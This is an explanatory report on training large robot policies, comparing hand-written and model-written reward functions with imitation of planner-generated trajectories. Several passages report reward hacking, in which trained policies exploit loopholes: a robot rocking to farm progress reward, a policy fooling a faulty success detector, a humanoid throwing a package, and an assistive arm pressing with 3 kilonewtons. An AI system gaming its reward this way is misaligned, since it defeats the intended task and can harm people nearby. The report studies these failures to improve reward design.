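# Reward engineering and imitation of generated trajectories in the training of large robot models

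## Rewards, demonstrations and large robot policies: the basic terms

Many research robots that handle objects or navigate buildings run on a single neural network, called the policy, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's next movement. Engineers train the policy in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot practises by trial and error, and a reward function gives its behaviour at each moment a numerical score. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, which may be a person steering the robot or a program that can already solve the task, so no reward function is needed.

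Reward engineering means writing, testing and revising a reward function by hand until training produces the desired behaviour. Many robotics groups think it takes too much expert labour, and many also consider RL unstable in large networks. They propose instead to have planners and other programs generate examples of the task, mostly in simulation, and to train the policy to copy them.

### A robot looking for a mug

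Suppose a robot is told to "locate a mug and pick up that mug". This is one of four tasks in the household benchmark that Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) built for *SPOC*, the work that most directly makes the case for copying planners. Their robot has a wheeled base and one arm. At each step its *observation* is a pair of colour images, one from a camera facing the direction of travel and one from a camera facing the arm. It has no depth sensor or map. Its *action* is one of 20 commands: drive 20 cm forwards or back, turn by 6 or 30 degrees either way, shift the arm by 2 or 10 cm either way along one of two axes, rotate the gripper by 10 degrees either way, pick up, drop, declare a subtask done, or stop.

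The *policy* gives each of the 20 commands a probability, and the robot carries out one drawn from that distribution. A single pair of images is seldom enough to choose well, since the mug may be in a room the robot has not entered, or in one it left a minute ago. The policy therefore also takes in earlier images and actions. The actions matter because, when an object has moved, the robot may have pushed it (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Physical AI*, 2026).

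An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to the stop command or the time limit. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions recorded during an episode. The *success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the task, and completion needs a careful definition. In the simulator that Ehsani and colleagues use, a pick-up succeeds if the object is within 6 cm of the gripper, while on the physical robot a separate grasping routine has to grasp the object. They test on about 195 episodes per task on average. With that many episodes, chance alone typically shifts a success rate near 50% by three or four percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

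### Two training objectives

The same network can serve either method. What changes is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, set the two objectives next to each other, and in slightly simplified notation they are as follows. RL looks for network weights θ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

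and behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, looks for weights that minimise

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\tau\in D}\;\sum_{t}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t,g),\,a^{*}_t\big).$$

In the RL formula, *r* is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for grasping the mug counts for 0.37 if it comes at step 100 and 0.13 if it comes at step 200. The most important symbol is the τ ∼ π under the expectation, which means that the average is taken over episodes the policy itself produces, so every change to the policy's weights also changes the data.

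In the cloning formula, *D* is a fixed set of expert trajectories, *h* is the history of observations and actions up to step *t*, *g* is the instruction and *a\** is the action the expert took. The loss ℓ measures how far the policy's prediction is from that action. With 20 commands to choose from, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's choice. A policy that gives every command equal probability has a loss of 3.0 per step, and one that gives the expert's choice a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1.

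RL needs a reward function and an environment where the robot can fail thousands of times and start again. This is awkward on physical hardware because someone has to reset the room after each trial and an exploring robot can damage itself or its surroundings, as *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes. Behaviour cloning can learn from a stored set of trajectories worth copying, but its loss doesn't measure whether the robot ever grasped the mug. A policy can match the expert on nearly every step and still fail through compounding error, in which small mistakes lead it into situations missing from its training data, where it makes more mistakes.

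### Sparse and dense rewards, critics and PPO

The simplest reward for the mug task is 1 when the gripper holds the mug and 0 at every other moment. This is a *sparse reward*, a reward given only for completing the task or a main stage of it. It takes one line of code, but an untrained policy, choosing more or less at random among 20 commands, will almost never cross a house and pick up a mug, so it receives thousands of zeros and has nothing to learn from.

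A *dense reward* is given at many steps for signs of progress, such as each centimetre the robot moves closer to the mug, so learning can start right away. But *Physical AI* warns that badly designed dense rewards lead to unintended behaviour. If the mug is behind a wall and the reward measures straight-line distance, the robot can collect most of the reward by driving up to the wall. Going round by the door then takes it farther from the mug, so it loses some of that reward.

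Even with a well-written reward, the training program has to work out which actions led to it. A left turn at a doorway, for example, may lead to a reward eighty steps later. Most current methods use a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. The policy is called the *actor*. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, its *advantage* is positive and training makes the action more probable; if worse, less probable. The critic can be small. Liu and colleagues added a three-layer critic to a policy built around a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the two shared the rest of the network. Giving the critic its own copy of the large network produced about the same reward, but training was 35% slower and took 81 GB of graphics memory instead of 44.

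The RL algorithm that appears most often in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates the advantage of each action using the critic, updates the weights on that batch, then discards the batch and collects another. During the update, it computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. The objective stops rewarding the change once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated control tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. This is evidence that oversized updates do damage, but the network had only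 two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the experiment is little guide to how PPO behaves in a network of several billion parameters.

### Simulation and privileged information

A robot can fail in simulation with little consequence. Ehsani and colleagues generated about 200,000 virtual houses of one to eight rooms and furnished them from a collection of about 41,000 three-dimensional objects. More realistic physics and images reduce the number of steps the simulator can compute per second. A policy that works in simulation must then work on a physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer.

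A simulator also stores the exact position of every object and the floor plan of every house. These facts are called *privileged information* because they are available during training but not when the trained robot is deployed. Both training methods use them. A reward for approaching the mug depends on the robot's distance from it, which the simulator computes from the stored coordinates. A planner uses the same coordinates to compute a shortest path across the unobstructed floor, drives the robot along it, and moves the arm step by step to the mug's known position.

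Recording the camera images alongside the planner's actions gives a *generated trajectory*, meaning one that a program produced without a person steering. A policy trained on it receives the images and actions but not the coordinates. The policy is therefore copying an expert that went straight to the mug without having to look for it. Any loss in performance that results from this difference in information is called the *imitation gap*.

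### What a large robot policy consists of

The large policies in this report are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and extends it to output actions. Researchers hope that a network trained on many photographs of mugs, for example, will need fewer robot examples to find one. VLAs are a type of *robot foundation model*, a large policy trained on many tasks and meant to be reused or adapted for new ones.

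A typical current VLA has two parts. The *backbone*, which comes from the vision-language model, turns the images and the instruction into internal features. A smaller *action head* turns those features, together with readings of the robot's own joints, into a short sequence of movements, often a dozen or more steps long. In π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, the backbone has about 3.2 billion parameters and the action head 0.4 billion, according to *NestedVLA* (2026). The action head in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) has 1.15 billion. As of October 2026, *Physical AI* put VLAs with openly released weights at 1 to 7 billion parameters in total. A month later, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached an action head to a backbone of 552 billion parameters, but trained only the head.

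The form of the behaviour cloning loss depends on the model's output. OpenVLA, the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues worked with, divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and predicts the bin as if it were a word, with the same cross-entropy loss as in the mug example. Newer models mostly use flow matching, which is still supervised copying of recorded actions but handles continuous movements. In training, a recorded run of actions *A* is mixed with random noise ε in some proportion, and the head learns to predict the difference *A* − ε from the mixture. At run time, the head starts from pure noise and uses its predictions to turn the noise into a usable movement in a few small steps (four in ScaleVLA).

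The survey that described the hazards of practising on hardware reported that, in mid-2025, the vast majority of VLAs were trained by imitation. RL has since been added mainly as a second stage, as in π\*0.6, which improves from its own experience in deployment. SPOC puts a three-layer transformer on top of pretrained image and text encoders. It contains no large language model and is not a VLA, which affects how far its results carry over to these models.

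### The case against rewards, and whose trajectories replace them

The first of two arguments for copying generated trajectories is that it avoids the effort and inefficiency of RL. Ehsani and colleagues argue that RL with dense rewards requires extensive reward shaping and extra training losses, and even then is often too slow and ineffective on long tasks. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a 2026 review by Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, likewise lists sample inefficiency and reward engineering among RL's main limitations, and cites as an advantage of imitation that nobody has to define a reward.

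The second part of the argument is that RL is unstable. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, as hard to scale to large VLAs because training is unstable and needs too many samples. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that VLAs are highly prone to a collapse in performance during RL on physical robots, especially in fine manipulation. Both papers still use RL. The first gives the policy predictions of future states and their value, and the second mixes similar expert examples into every update. The complaint about labour comes most sharply from people who trained a fairly small network, while the complaint about instability comes from people who train large ones, and one complaint could be right and the other wrong.

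Cost also depends on who produces the trajectories. Most of the data behind VLAs come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. RT-1, an early large policy from Google, used about 130,000 such episodes from 13 robots, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, used roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. Psiris and colleagues attribute the expense to hardware and operators' time, and add that the recordings contain hesitations and failures that are expensive to remove by hand. *LeRobot* (2026) notes that teleoperation equipment is getting cheaper, and a stronger backbone can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. On one simulated test suite, Yu and colleagues got 87.8% success from 10 demonstrations per task with their largest backbone, against 85.6% from 50 with a 2-billion-parameter one. Still, a group that replaces reward engineering with teleoperation exchanges one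 kind of skilled labour for another, and it is not obvious that this lowers the cost.

When a program generates the demonstrations, each new episode takes only computer time once the planner and the virtual houses exist. Ehsani and colleagues could therefore train on an average of 90,000 episodes per task. But somebody has to write the planner, and theirs needed separate routines for navigating, grasping and touring every room of a house, all of which relied on privileged information. Such code is fairly short for a mug at known coordinates, but folding a shirt has no shortest path to compute, and writing a program that does it reliably may well take more expert labour than writing a reward that recognises a folded shirt.

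## Writing a reward function by hand: the method and its costs

An engineer who wants to train the mug-fetching robot by RL usually arrives at the reward function by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe a loop in which the engineer writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, watches how the policy behaves, and revises the reward function, repeating until satisfied. On the mug task, the revisions might go like this. The first version rewards only a grasp, and the policy learns nothing. The second also rewards getting closer to the mug, and the robot reaches it but knocks it off the table. The third adds a penalty for hitting things, and the robot stops well short of the table because standing still is the surest way to avoid the penalty. The fourth therefore reduces the penalty.

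Since the reward itself keeps changing, the engineer needs another way to compare versions, such as the success rate or an impression from watching videos. The engineer may also have to revise the reward again after training. He and Dragan (2021) point out in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* that a reward that works in every test scene can still produce bad behaviour in a scene nobody foresaw, such as an unusual road layout for a self-driving car.

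### Why a reward for success alone often teaches nothing

Suppose an untrained policy completes the task by luck in one episode out of 1,000, which is a high estimate for a robot that has to cross a house. If the training program collects 192 episodes before each update, the chance that none succeeds is 0.999¹⁹², or about 83%. Every reward in such a batch is zero. The critic soon learns to predict zero, so no action looks better or worse than expected, and the update has no information about which actions to make more likely.

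At that rate, roughly one update in six includes a success, and the program needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one. If luck produces only one success in 100,000 episodes, it needs about 300,000. A single success also tends to raise the probability of every action in the episode, including mistakes, and only many more successes can separate the useful actions from the rest.

The difficulty depends heavily on the starting policy. A robot that already succeeds once in 20 attempts will produce nine or ten successes per batch, so a sparse reward may be enough for a policy trained by imitation. Engineers who start with an untrained policy generally add rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*.

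### A progress reward that pays the robot to rock back and forth

Suppose the engineer gives the robot a reward of 0.2 for each step that brings it nearer the mug and 10 for the grasp, which ends the episode. There is no penalty for retreating, since the robot sometimes has to back away from furniture. A robot that drives straight to the mug in 20 steps receives 20 × 0.2 + 10 = 14. A robot that rocks forwards and backwards for 400 steps moves nearer 200 times and receives 200 × 0.2 = 40. RL maximises total reward, so a better algorithm will only arrive at the rocking sooner.

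These totals ignore the discount factor, which can reverse the result. With γ at 0.99, the direct route is worth 11.9 and the rocking 9.9, so the reward works as intended. With γ at 0.999, the direct route is worth 13.8 and the rocking 33. An engineer who raises the discount factor to make the policy plan further ahead can therefore make rocking the higher-scoring behavior without changing the reward function.

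Something very similar happened in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

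### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to charge 0.2 for every step away from the mug. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which should be higher the more promising the state is. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns, on top of the original reward,

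$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

For the mug, Φ can be −0.2 times the number of steps left, which makes it −4 at the start and 0 at the mug. Ignoring the discount, a step nearer earns 0.2 and a step back loses 0.2. The direct route still earns 14, while 400 steps of rocking now earn nothing. Brown University (2024) lecture slides give the intuition that a safe shaping reward adds up to zero around any loop that returns the robot to where it started.

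The general proof takes one line. Over an episode of *T* steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. That term depends on where the episode began, and nothing the robot does can change it. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and, as Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without special knowledge of the environment and its rewards, no other form of shaping reward carries this guarantee.

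The theorem does not cover learning speed, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ. The potential is therefore a first guess at how much reward is still to come, and a bad guess takes time to correct. If Φ is based on straight-line distance and the mug is behind a wall, going round by the door is still the best policy, but the robot may take a long time to discover it. The length of the path round the wall would be a much better basis for Φ, but computing it requires a shortest-path planner, which is also most of what an engineer needs to generate navigation demonstrations.

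*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the guarantee fails when a time limit ends an episode in a state with non-zero potential. A robot one step from the mug when time runs out keeps 3.8 in shaping rewards, while one still in the next room keeps less, so the shaping rewards can change which policy is best. The standard fix, from Grzes in 2017, sets the potential of the last state to zero, whatever that state is. This restores the guarantee, but every failed episode then earns the same total reward, so a near miss scores no better than an episode in which the robot never left the room.

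Shaping of this kind also cannot correct a mistake in the original reward. If the engineer's test for a grasp passes when the gripper merely touches the mug, touching the mug remains the best policy. The theorem also does not specify how to weigh speed against collisions or smooth movement, and much of the tuning in practice involves weights like these. In He and Dragan's simplified driving task, for example, the reward is a weighted sum of six terms, covering speed, steering and braking effort, lane position, other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road.

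Potential-based shaping may still save labour. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on how large the engineer made each term, so the terms were easier to tune.

### How practitioners write rewards, and how well

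The fullest evidence on how people design reward functions in practice comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). It surveyed 24 people from two companies and two American universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. For half of them, the most recent was for a robotics task. Twenty-two of the 24 (92%) had refined the reward by trial and error, and 15 had started from a reward function someone else had written. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole.

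Booth and colleagues then tested whether a reward tuned for one training set-up still works in another. Their test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 of these functions and ranked them by the score the agents accumulated during training.

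Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely changed the ranking of the rewards. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement was 0.07. Changing the learning rate gave 0.11. With 107 rewards written by human experts, agreement between pairs of RL algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of those rewards led to about 139,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm and about 15,000 with another. The score accumulates throughout training, so it penalises slow learning as well as bad final behaviour, and the grid of 5,196 rewards contains many that no engineer would choose. The 107 human-written rewards are better evidence than the grid, and their ranking also depended on the training setup. For both PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, the best of the 107 was the task score with no shaping.

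Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with RL experience, most of them graduate students, spend an hour on this problem. Participants could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and they tried 4.1 rewards on average. Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task score, 97% of participants shaped the reward. 53% ended with an invalid reward, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, an agent maximising it perfectly would not do the task as well as it could. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

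The usual cause, as in the mug example, was scoring each situation by how good it seemed in itself. Five in six participants did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty because they thought this was better than being thirsty, but the best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

The study's other main result is weaker. Booth and colleagues report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 to whom the test applied) overfitted their reward, meaning that a reward they had tried but not submitted did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. They counted a margin of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes as clearly better, which is only four steps per 200-step episode. The test also compared each participant's final choice with every other reward that person had tried, under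 all three algorithms, so some of the final choices probably fell short by chance.

Research groups working on larger problems have similar habits. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on RL for autonomous driving and judged that at least 13 used shaped rewards, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Of the ten they examined closely, eight shaped their rewards, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it changed the best policy. Ng and colleagues had published a way to keep the best policy unchanged two decades earlier. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

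Knox and colleagues tested the ten reward functions by comparing the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher total. None of the nine required a collision rate below the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 for driving to score higher than staying parked, though one came from a racing game, where collisions matter less. Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach a policy early in training never to move. They propose starting with a light penalty and raising it as the policy improves, so that the final reward is one the designer would defend.

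Two small studies have tested whether better feedback helps. In both, the feedback was a score between −1 and 1 measuring how closely a reward function's ranking of recorded episodes matches an expert's. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid and asked which would train the better agent. Without the score, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With it, they chose correctly 93 to 95% of the time. They also took roughly half as long, but with so few people the difference in time could be chance, and the measured time excludes the work of ranking the episodes.

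In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft. The five who worked without the score changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The six who had the score averaged 44 changes and reported a 30% lower mental workload, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts. These averages can hide large differences between so few people. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 points, which is what would result if one person's reward worked every time and the other four never did. Participants did not train agents while tuning, because training would have taken too long for the session. They saw only how each set of weights scored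 15 pairs of recorded landings, so the 50 changes were quick adjustments rather than 50 passes through the full loop.

### Expert time, computation, sensors and repetition

The labour argument for copying generated trajectories rests mainly on expert time, which has been measured least. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, call manual reward specification a major bottleneck for robots, and Ehsani and colleagues make a similar complaint, but both are speaking from experience and give no figures for hours spent. The observation and user studies measured people at work, but on toy problems and in sessions of about an hour. None timed an engineer writing a reward for a robot arm or compared that with the time needed to write a planner for the same task. They did find that about half of the experts failed to specify a four-number reward correctly. An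 engineer who makes such a mistake may need many extra passes through the loop, or may never notice it. Language models that draft and revise rewards are also changing how much time a person has to spend on this work.

Computing time per attempt is easier to measure, and it ranges from minutes to days. In the food-and-water grid, training one agent with a neural network took Booth and colleagues 3 to 11 minutes. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) used a detailed simulation of the human arm to study pointing and tracking movements, and each policy could take 12 to 72 hours to train. Four attempts in sequence would take 2 to 12 days, most of it spent waiting. Fast simulators and graphics processors shorten training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes automated reward searches that train 40 policies each.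 For a simulated humanoid, 93 such searches took about 2,200 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 35 minutes per policy.

All these policies are far smaller than a VLA, which needs much more compute for each attempt at a reward function. A group could save compute by tuning the reward on a small network and reusing it for the large one. Booth and colleagues did not vary network size, but their rankings of reward functions changed so much with the algorithm and its settings that some of the tuning would probably not carry over.

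A physical robot also needs a way to measure its reward. Without a simulator's stored coordinates, it has to estimate its distance from the mug from camera images at every step. Even a sparse reward requires a reliable way to detect success. Gumbsch and colleagues mention fragile tricks such as counting coloured pixels in one part of the image to check whether an object is in place. A policy can exploit a detector that reports success too early. In one of the group's simulated tasks, fitting a nut, the policy learned to collect more and more reward from a faulty automatic judge without ever completing the task.

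*ENPIRE* (2026) illustrates what a good detector involves. To decide whether a zip tie is fastened, the system finds the relevant objects in two camera views, crops the images, uses depth to remove the background, and applies a geometric test, all within 150 milliseconds. For inserting a pin, the reward combines visual alignment, insertion depth and contact force, so the robot also needs an estimate of the force at its gripper. A coding agent built both detectors. People supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the detector had to be. This suggests that measuring rewards is getting easier, at least for tasks with a clear visible result. Groups that train entirely in simulation avoid this work, whether they use RL or copy a planner.

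Having to write a new reward for each task could matter most for a robot foundation model, which may have to learn hundreds of tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues say that each reward takes task-specific expertise, but they again assert this from experience. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, most respondents had begun with an existing reward, which gives some reason to expect less work. A reward for picking up a mug also works for a bowl once the program has the bowl's position, and many household tasks consist of moving one object to one place. Folding a shirt or wiping a table needs a new measure of progress, so somebody has to repeat the whole loop for those tasks.

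## Rewards written or learned by models instead of people

The labour argument depends on a person writing and revising the reward by hand. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to avoid this. A language model can write the reward as code and revise it after each round of training. A vision-language model can estimate from the robot's camera images how much of the task is done. For whole-body movement, the reward can measure how closely the robot follows a recording of a person, so a single formula covers thousands of movements.

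### Language models that write reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 in place of an engineer to write reward functions and revise them after training. For the mug task, GPT-4 would receive the instruction and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code shows which quantities the simulator stores, such as the positions of the mug and the gripper, and GPT-4 writes Python functions that compute a reward from them. It writes 16 at a time because some will not run. PPO trains a policy with each working function, and a separate task score, supplied by a person, is used to select the best one. GPT-4 then revises that function using a log of how each of its terms changed during training. For example, it can rescale or replace a collision penalty that stayed near zero throughout. The search ends after five rounds.

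On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, the generated rewards matched or beat the benchmarks' own rewards on 24 (83%). RL researchers had written the benchmark rewards, and Ma and colleagues kept PPO settings already tuned for them, which gave the human rewards some advantage. But each search trained up to 80 policies, or up to 400 over the five searches per task, whereas the people Booth and colleagues watched tried about four rewards each. On some of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from the human reward, and the result was better than either the human reward or a search from scratch. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits the mistakes people made on the food-and-water grid.

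Many groups have since published variants of this search, each with its own tasks, language model and training set-up. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) rebuilds 14 methods in one program, BIRD, to compare them fairly. It divides the loop into five stages. A model generates candidate rewards, the program checks that the code works, RL trains a policy under each reward, the program evaluates the policies, and the best reward goes back to the model for revision. The evaluation can use a task score or a vision-language model that watches the robot.

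One batch from BIRD shows why it is hard to judge rewards without training policies on them. For a task in which a robot arm presses a button, the language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the code check. After a million simulated steps of training with each, the best reward had produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst had produced one that never succeeded. Detecting bad rewards before training would save a lot of computation. BIRD tested whether each reward gave an expert's trajectory a higher total than a random trajectory, but this test rejected none of about 600 candidates.

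They then compared six methods on up to 21 simulated tasks, with the same language model, Claude Opus 5, writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the differences among the others were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The sixth method, CARD, trains only four policies per search. It did worse, but by less than a tenfold cut in training would suggest, so more efficient searches may be possible.

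The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- letting the language model see the previous four turns of its work.

Earlier papers had proposed many of the other 26 as improvements, and several were the researchers' own ideas. People's intuitions about how to automate reward design seem about as unreliable as their intuitions about rewards.

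### High scores from unwanted behaviour

An automated search trains many policies to maximise rewards and keeps the ones with the highest task score. If the score has a loophole, the search tends to find it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated humanoid should walk up to a package and push it to a target. Eureka's method found a reward under which the humanoid threw the package there. The throw counted as a success because the task score depended only on where the package ended up.

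Lee and colleagues' own method, RDA, adds a vision-language model that analyses videos of each trained policy. In one round on the package task, it detected that the humanoid was leaning its torso on the box. The revised reward counted forward movement only while both hands were touching the box. Over four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka's, though their success rate was slightly lower. Each search trained 40 policies on these tasks and 20 on simpler tabletop ones, and Lee and colleagues name this amount of training as a limitation. Another vision-language model produced the scores for following instructions, so they are only as reliable as its judgements of robot behaviour.

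BIRD gives some reason to doubt that a vision-language model can judge robot policies as well as people can. Two of its authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each clip, for whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on tabletop tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78). On tasks where a robot assists a patient, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because the raters could not see whether a tool was touching its target or how hard it was pressing. A vision-language model that judged the same policies did about as well as the raters on poor policies, but on good ones its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly 0.23 for the raters.

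One assistive policy learned to scratch an itch on a patient's arm and scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg. The humanoids meant to walk or crawl mostly flailed. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand that made the humanoid hop facing backwards or rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

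The finer comparisons are weak evidence because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The contact force of 3 kilonewtons was measured, however, and hopping backwards is easy to distinguish from walking. In both cases the fault was in the task score, which people had written and most of the searches used to rank their candidates. The language model had taken over writing the dense reward, but people still had to define good behaviour exactly in the task score.

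### Reward models that watch the robot

Reward code needs object positions, so it works best in a simulator. A learned reward model uses images instead and can in principle score any task that can be described in words. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built theirs from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. The input is the instruction and the current camera image, sometimes with the first image of the episode for comparison. The output is a short text that a program converts into a number. They trained three versions: one estimates progress from 0 to 1 in tenths, one judges whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two images is closer to the goal.

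The training labels take no human effort because they are based on elapsed time. Wu and colleagues took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recorded episode in 24 datasets of robots, people handling objects, and simulations, and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These labels are accurate only if a task advances at a steady pace, which is only roughly true. If a robot waits in front of a mug for ten seconds, for example, the label still goes up. On new recordings, the trained progress model came within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the original Qwen3-VL.

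The progress reward gave a small gain when used for RL. Wu and colleagues started from a π0.5 policy already trained by imitation, which succeeded in 55.6% of attempts on simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. After about 768,000 steps of PPO with the progress reward, the policy succeeded in 58.9% of attempts. With the simulator's own reward, which uses privileged information, it reached 60.7%. They trained only one policy per reward, and repeated tests of the same policy typically varied by two or three points, so the order of these results could easily change. Adding the outputs of the three reward models gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy. Two of three reward models from other groups lowered the policy's success rate.

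Wu and colleagues found that the progress model's estimates were more accurate after RL than before. When they compared pairs of situations, the model's ranking matched the simulator's 80% of the time before RL and 93% after it. This is reassuring because the estimates would have become less accurate if the policy had learned to fool the model, although 30 rounds of updates gave the policy little time to learn how.

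Running the reward model also takes computation. One progress estimate takes 0.36 seconds, so the training program computes one every ten steps and reuses it in between. Even so, 768,000 steps require 76,800 estimates, which take nearly eight hours if they run one after another. Comparing two images takes about seven seconds because the model writes out its reasoning first, so the same number of comparisons would take more than six days.

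On physical robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress model to choose what to imitate. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, duplicated the attempts that scored well, cut middling ones off shortly after their best moment, and discarded the rest. Training on this selection raised success on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. The largest gain was in pulling a tissue from its box, from 8% to 88%. Selecting attempts with the original Qwen3-VL gave an even better result on that task (95%) but cut success at opening a drawer from 47% to 18%. It would have been useful to compare the model's selection with a person's. Sorting the same 240 attempts by hand would probably have taken no more than an afternoon.

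### A reward model used only at the start

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models briefly, which avoids training a reward model and most of the computation needed to run one. Its method, VLLR, fine-tunes the SPOC policy on the household tasks introduced earlier. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the rooms and objects in the house, which is privileged information, and splits the task into subgoals. A vision-language model then estimates progress from the last two camera images. Its estimates sometimes spike falsely, for instance when it mistakes another object for the target, so VLLR filters out isolated jumps and gives a reward only when progress passes its previous maximum.

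This reward trains only the critic, for the first 200,000 of up to 50 million steps. After that, the policy learns from a sparse reward for success and a small bonus for *self-certainty*, a measure of how strongly the policy prefers some actions over others:

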